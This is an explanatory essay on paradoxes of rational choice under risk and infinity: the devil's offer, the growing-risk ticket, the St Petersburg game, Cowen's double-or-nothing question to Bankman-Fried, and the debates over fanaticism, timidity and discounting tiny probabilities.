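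All of this assumes that Ms C knows the offer will stay open forever. *Deciding and time* also considers a subject who does not know that she faces infinitely many choices. Suppose she believes every morning that tomorrow will be her last chance. She intends to play tomorrow, so by step 3 she is right to wait today. The next morning she finds the offer is still open, forms the same belief about the following day, and waits again. She never plays, although each decision was reasonable given what she believed. *Deciding and time* argues that this paradox is only apparent and that a broadly standard theory of rationality can resolve it. In this example, at least, the mistake seems to lie in her beliefs, since after being wrong a hundred times she should have stopped expecting the next day to be her last chance.

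### Promises, resolve and chance

Ms C could avoid the problem if she could commit herself in advance. If the devil let her sign a binding contract to play on day 1,000, she would be back in the position of filling in the form, where many choices are excellent but none is best.

Meacham says that binding might mean either an additional option, like the contract, that removes a person's later choices, or the willpower to carry out whatever one has planned. He argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must mean the additional option, because willpower would not help someone who always follows standard decision theory. If the theory later favoured abandoning her plan, she would abandon it.

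Meacham also rejects their use of binding to defend the theory. They hold that a disastrous result is no objection to a theory of choice if it arises only for people who cannot bind themselves. Meacham argues that this principle has surprising consequences in other debates about rational choice and that we should give it up. This dispute matters more in Eve's case than in Ms C's. Standard decision theory leads Eve to ruin by steps she can foresee and endorse, but if Ms C foresees that she will never play, she has a decisive reason to play at once.

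Gustafsson doubts that a past resolution gives anyone a reason to act. If she resolves to play on day 1,000, she will still care about heaven and hell that day as she always has, and having picked the date will not improve her odds. He considers a person who plans to stop after a googolplex of trades, a number too large to write out. Since she chose the number arbitrarily, she would have no reason to care about it when she reached it, and would prefer to go on for another googolplex. If she could make herself unable to go on, that would be a further option at the start, like Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast.

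Arntzenius and colleagues give resolutions a larger role. They describe a man called Fred who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the result, so he never has a reason to prefer either answer. They still think it would be irrational for him not to form an intention at the start if doing so would make him more likely to win. By the same reasoning, Ms C should resolve to play on some late day if the resolution makes her more likely to play, even if it doesn't guarantee that she will.

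Gustafsson's tentative answer is to set aside any reason for continuing that would lose its force later, and to choose based on what remains. In the infinite money pump, this means turning down the first trade, and the woman loses nothing by keeping what she has. The nearest equivalent for Ms C is to play on day 1, which is much harsher because she would be accepting an even chance of eternal hell when waiting eight days would reduce it to one in ten. Day 9 may be an arbitrary choice, but by her own standards it is far better than day 1.

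He also suggests leaving the date to chance. Suppose that each day Ms C rolls a thousand-sided die and plays if it lands on 1. With probability one, she will eventually play. On average she will play on day 1,000, and her overall risk of losing is about one in 170. This is higher than the one in 1,001 risk of choosing day 1,000 in advance, because the die might land on 1 early. Gustafsson worries that when it does land on 1, she may be tempted to roll again. Her own reasoning supports doing so, because ignoring the die today improves her odds if she can trust herself to obey it in future.

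An involuntary lapse would not have this weakness. Suppose that each day there is a one-in-ten-million chance that Ms C loses patience and plays without thinking. She is certain to lapse eventually, so on every other day she is right to wait. She will wait more than 27,000 years on average, and her risk of losing will be about one in 660,000. The same lapses would ruin Eve. If she has even a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in to each new piece, independently of the others, she will almost certainly take infinitely many, as Arntzenius and colleagues note, crediting the philosopher Jamie Dreier.

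## A different devil: longer life at a growing risk

Ms C can wait any finite number of days and still have a good chance of heaven; only waiting forever is certain to ruin her. In the growing-risk puzzle, a finite number of attractive steps can make ruin almost certain, because each step lowers the chance of winning instead of raising it.

### The devil's ticket

Beckstead and Thomas tell roughly this story. A dying woman knows that there is no afterlife, but God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he then offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After an hour she has made 50,000 trades, and she dies that night.

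| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 0.990 | 9.9 × 10^9 |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 0.5 | 5 × 10^692 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 | 1.9 × 10^49,978 |

Each trade, from the first to the last, multiplies her expected years by 10 × 0.999, or 9.99. Refusing any one of them looks overcautious, since she would give up a life ten times as long to avoid losing a thousandth of her chance of living. But if she accepts them all, she exchanges a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death.

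She might reply that extra years matter less and less to her. But if each tenfold increase in her lifespan adds the same amount of value, she should still make 999 trades before stopping, which leaves her only a 37% chance of surviving the night.

An earlier version, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009), is designed to get around that reply. The player starts with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. A being called Omega offers to replace the lifespan with ten *to the power of* that lifespan. In return, the player pays a penny and has their chance of survival multiplied by 0.999999. Even someone who cares only about the number of zeros gains enormously, because it rises from ten billion to 10^(10^10). Omega repeats the offer without charging again, and after about 2.3 billion steps the player has one chance in 10^1000 of surviving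 the hour.

Omega then offers to restore the original 80% gamble for another penny. The player accepts and is back where they started, but two cents poorer.

Yudkowsky credits the argument to Wei Dai, who had used it against unbounded utility. Dai pointed out that a person who places no upper limit on the value of a longer life must prefer some minuscule chance of a vast lifespan to an 80% chance of a merely long one. Yudkowsky added a series of small steps leading to that gamble, so that anyone who rejects the final gamble has to refuse some particular step. He admitted that the dilemma confused him. One reader advised him to refuse a step arbitrarily, since human motives are inconsistent.

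### Why Ms C's remedies do not help

The two puzzles have a devil and a series of tempting steps in common, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | The Devil's Offer | The growing-risk puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | Always heaven | Ten times as many years after each trade |
| The chance of winning | Rises towards 1 | Falls towards 0 |
| The cost of another step | A day of torment | A thousandth of the remaining chance |
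| The likely route to ruin | Never playing | Trading too often and losing |

Ms C would do well to write down a large number and play on that day. The same approach would be dangerous for the woman with the ticket, because later tickets carry more risk. She would face the same problem if the devil showed her all 50,001 tickets at once and let her choose one, so looking ahead more carefully or binding herself to a plan wouldn't solve it. The series has an end, and the last ticket is the best option by the standard rule because it has the most expected years, yet it looks like a terrible choice.

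### The St Petersburg game

The growing-risk puzzle is related to the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins 2 units of utility if heads comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The chance that heads first comes on toss n is 1/2^n and the prize is 2^n, so each possible toss adds 1 to the expected value. The expected value is therefore 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

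By the standard rule she should give up any finite prize to play once. Yet half the time she would win only 2 units, and she would win more than 1,000 only about once in 512 games. In the original version the prizes were sums of money, which makes the result easier to avoid. If the bank could pay no more than 2^30 units, about a billion, the game would be worth only 31 units. That answer doesn't work when the prizes are units of utility and utility has no ceiling.

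Beckstead and Thomas point out another oddity. Suppose the player holds tickets for two separate games. Whatever prize she wins in the first will be finite, so she would gladly swap it for the unplayed second ticket. But before either game begins, the tickets are equally good.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which are related to the surreal numbers, to assign the game a definite infinite value. That value is roughly the base-2 logarithm of ω, the infinite number used as a reference. This is small for an infinite value, which fits the finite case, where doubling the bank's funds adds only one unit to the game's value. A player following this method should still be indifferent between the ticket and a guaranteed outcome worth that infinite amount, which the paper counts as a difficulty.

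### Double or nothing

The St Petersburg player has no decisions to make once the tossing starts. In a double-or-nothing game, she has to choose when to stop.

Tyler Cowen described such a game to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). The game has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Cowen asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing.

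Bankman-Fried had just agreed, "very strongly", that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He first checked that the two Earths would not interact, because a copy would not double the value if people from one Earth would eventually have settled the other anyway. Cowen asked whether repeated play would simply lead to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

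If each surviving Earth counts equally, one round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 Earths, and each further round multiplies that by 1.02.

| Rounds | Earths after winning every round | Chance of winning every round | Expected Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in 840 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | about 6 in 10^30 | 7.2 |

The expected value keeps rising because Bankman-Fried's happy ending is possible after any finite number of rounds. But if he never stops, he loses everything with probability 1, so never stopping is worth nothing, even though stopping after n rounds is worth more the larger n is. Ms C's chance of heaven also keeps rising and then drops suddenly at "never". In Cowen's game, the chance of survival falls smoothly to zero, and only the expected value drops suddenly. A large finite number is therefore a good answer for Ms C,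 but for Bankman-Fried it means almost certain ruin.

Cowen (2024) brought the exchange back to public notice in March 2024 by reposting it in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. He set it beside a remark by Judge Kaplan, who presided over Bankman-Fried's fraud case, about a man "willing to flip a coin" over the existence of life on earth. The judge also objected that Bankman-Fried had spent customers' money that was not his to use, which would be wrong whatever the right attitude to risk.

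### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Someone who would take the last ticket accepts fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, a tiny chance of a large enough good is better. *Tiny probabilities of great value* uses the example of Utopia. However good Utopia is, and however small the chance, there could be a Mega Utopia so good that the chance of it would be worth more than a certain Utopia. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no ceiling on value is committed to this, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance has the higher expected value if the prize is more than a trillion times as good.

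Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness. They prove that anyone who avoids it must either be *timid*, holding that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight extra risk, or give up transitivity, the principle that when one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. Suppose a larger prize can always make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. Then a series of gambles, each better than the one before, leads from any sure good down to as small a chance as one likes. If transitivity holds, the last gamble is better than the sure good, and accepting that is reckless.

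If the woman gives up transitivity, she can prefer each ticket to the one before and still prefer the first to the last. Yudkowsky's story illustrates the usual objection to such preferences, because his player pays to end up back at the start and could be led to do it again. Beckstead and Thomas largely set this option aside, though they say their results might reasonably make someone more sympathetic to it.

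Timidity matches the common reaction that she should stop somewhere. The most familiar way to be timid is to put a ceiling on utility, but the same ceiling causes problems in other choices. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to the ceiling, and she is choosing between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives her 10^10 happy years on heads and about an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10^80 happy years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails. With this ceiling, she should choose the first gamble, because the extra years add less to her utility than the extra second takes away. Neither gamble involves tiny probabilities, so the strangeness of long shots can't explain the result.

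If the value of the whole world has a ceiling, and enough wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies, then the world is already near that ceiling, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would barely improve it. A defender of the ceiling could count only the good that our own actions can affect, but Beckstead and Thomas doubt that this would solve the problem, since nearby lives that our actions leave unchanged can also bring the total close to the ceiling.

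They also have an argument against timidity that does not depend on a ceiling. Suppose a raffle offers a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might hold that this is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose a winning ticket instead saves 10,000 lives 99 times out of 100 and 999 lives otherwise. That seems a clear improvement. Suppose we make 1,000 such changes in all, each multiplying the larger number by ten and taking one life from the smaller. The raffle then offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. The timid person has to say that at least one of these changes was not an improvement, even though each gave up only one life, in an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and saved ten times as many lives in an outcome 99 times as likely.

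Recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person can build a gamble like the St Petersburg game even if she does not maximise expected value. She begins with some prize, finds a larger one such that an even chance of it is better than having the first for sure, then a still larger one such that a quarter chance of it is better than having the second for sure, and so on. A single gamble that offers all these chances is better than every one of its possible results. This contradicts the natural principle that an option is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other, because the gamble would then have to be better than itself.

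A reckless person also becomes obsessed with infinite prizes. If she prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous finite life to a hundred certain years, she must also prefer the same chance of living forever to those hundred years. Given a further assumption about comparing gambles case by case, she must always prefer a higher chance of an infinite good to a lower one, whatever finite consolation prize comes with the lower chance.

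This is very close to step 3 of the argument for waiting. The sacrifices differ slightly, since Ms C waits extra days for heaven instead of giving up a consolation prize. But anyone who accepts all the devil's trades will find it hard to explain why Ms C should not wait another day.

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our distant descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. These descendants can build a magnificent finite utopia or keep searching for infinite value. If they are obsessed with infinity, they spend nearly everything on the search and continue even as they grow more certain that it will fail.

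Being unsure which theory is right may not avoid the problem. Suppose a woman thinks timidity is probably correct but gives recklessness a 1% chance, and she handles this uncertainty like any other, by expected utility. Her overall scale is then a weighted sum of the theories' scales. If one of them has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so she is still reckless. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may count against handling moral uncertainty in that way.

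### In defence of fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) accepts the conclusion that most people find absurd. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful future lives possible. Wilkinson argues that the research is the better choice even if the odds against success are 10^100 to 1, though he says this goes against his own intuition.

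He thinks such intuitions deserve little trust. In one study he cites, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If people treat a 1% chance as zero, their reaction to a chance of one in 10^100 may just be the same mistake.

This weakens the case against fanaticism but does little to support fanaticism itself. Wilkinson's simplest positive argument is a chain like the devil's, with strangers' lives as the prize. It relies on the intuition that a vast increase in the number saved makes up for a slightly lower chance of saving them. That intuition also concerns numbers nobody can picture, and Wilkinson concedes that a reader might consider rejecting it a small sacrifice for avoiding fanaticism.

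He puts more weight on the odd consequences of rejecting fanaticism. People who reject it, he argues, must let their ranking of present options depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. They must also often refuse to rank options the way they already know they would if they learned more. His Egyptian case resembles the distant galaxies in Beckstead and Thomas, and it troubles anyone who thinks the past is irrelevant to what we should do now.

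Wilkinson also answers Bradley Monton, who argues that maximising expected value is a good policy only over a long run that no human lives to see. Wilkinson replies that the long run for moral choices consists of countless decisions by many people, and that even long shots produce a net gain if repeated often enough. That works for separate bets. If a million Earths each played Cowen's game once, about 510,000 would win, leaving about 1,020,000 Earths, but if one Earth played a million times in a row, there would almost certainly be none left. Wilkinson's reply therefore supports charitable long shots much better than repeated double or nothing, where each bet risks everything won so far.

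Others still think the intuition should win. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* treats fanaticism as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory and defends a moderate alternative. Birnbaum's *Against being fanatical* (2025) argues against fanaticism from a formal account of how people build normative theories. *Evaluating the Infinite* leaves the matter open, but observes that similar trouble arises with large finite values, so the solution may not be a better theory of infinity. The devil's ticket supports that observation, because all its numbers are finite.

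### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A more direct remedy is to treat very small chances as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a 1714 letter. Monton has revived the idea and named it Nicolausian discounting.

The simplest version fails because almost any outcome is improbable if described precisely enough. A one-half chance of ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold, and ignoring them all would leave nothing to choose. Beckstead and Thomas therefore repair the proposal by ranking a gamble's results from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at either end, except to break ties.

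The repaired version still gives poor advice about the ticket. If the woman ignores chances below one in a million, every trade remains attractive until her chance of living falls to that level. She makes 13,808 trades, refuses the next, and almost certainly dies that night. A higher threshold would stop her sooner, but it would also lead her to ignore risks that sensible people insure against. Wherever the threshold is, 10^80 lives with a chance just below it count for no more than a single life with a chance just above it.

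The proposal gives Ms C two different answers, depending on what she ignores. If she ignores any gain in her chance of heaven smaller than one in a million, she plays on day 999 and takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of hell forever. She would play on the same day for a prize worth a million days of torment. But the gains she ignores after that day add up to one in a thousand, which is her entire remaining risk.

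She could notice this by looking further ahead. Playing on day 1,999 instead of day 999 would halve her risk. That is a reduction of one in 2,000, or 500 times her threshold, so step 3 implies that she should prefer the later day. Yet she also prefers day 999 to day 1,000, day 1,000 to day 1,001, and so on up to day 1,999, which makes her preferences circular.

Suppose instead that she ignores the *outcome* of eternal hell once its chance falls below one in a million. Her preferences are now consistent, but she waits until day 1,000,000. On the last day of waiting, she accepts a day of torment to reduce her risk by about one in a trillion. The next morning she treats heaven as certain, so she would not wait another hour.

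*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* presents a similar choice as a general problem for anyone who ignores small probabilities. They need a procedure for deciding which probabilities to ignore, and that procedure leads either to fanatical verdicts as bad as those of the standard theory or to circular preferences.

Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* defends a version that sorts risks by how abnormal they are instead of how probable. A person may ignore a possibility if it would be abnormal enough, meaning that it would call for special explanation if it happened. This may suit a bridge collapse or a bizarre mechanical failure, but it helps less with a fair draw, where a loss needs no more explanation than a win. Ms C's gamble is such a draw, so even on day 1,000,000 this view would not permit her to ignore the chance of losing.
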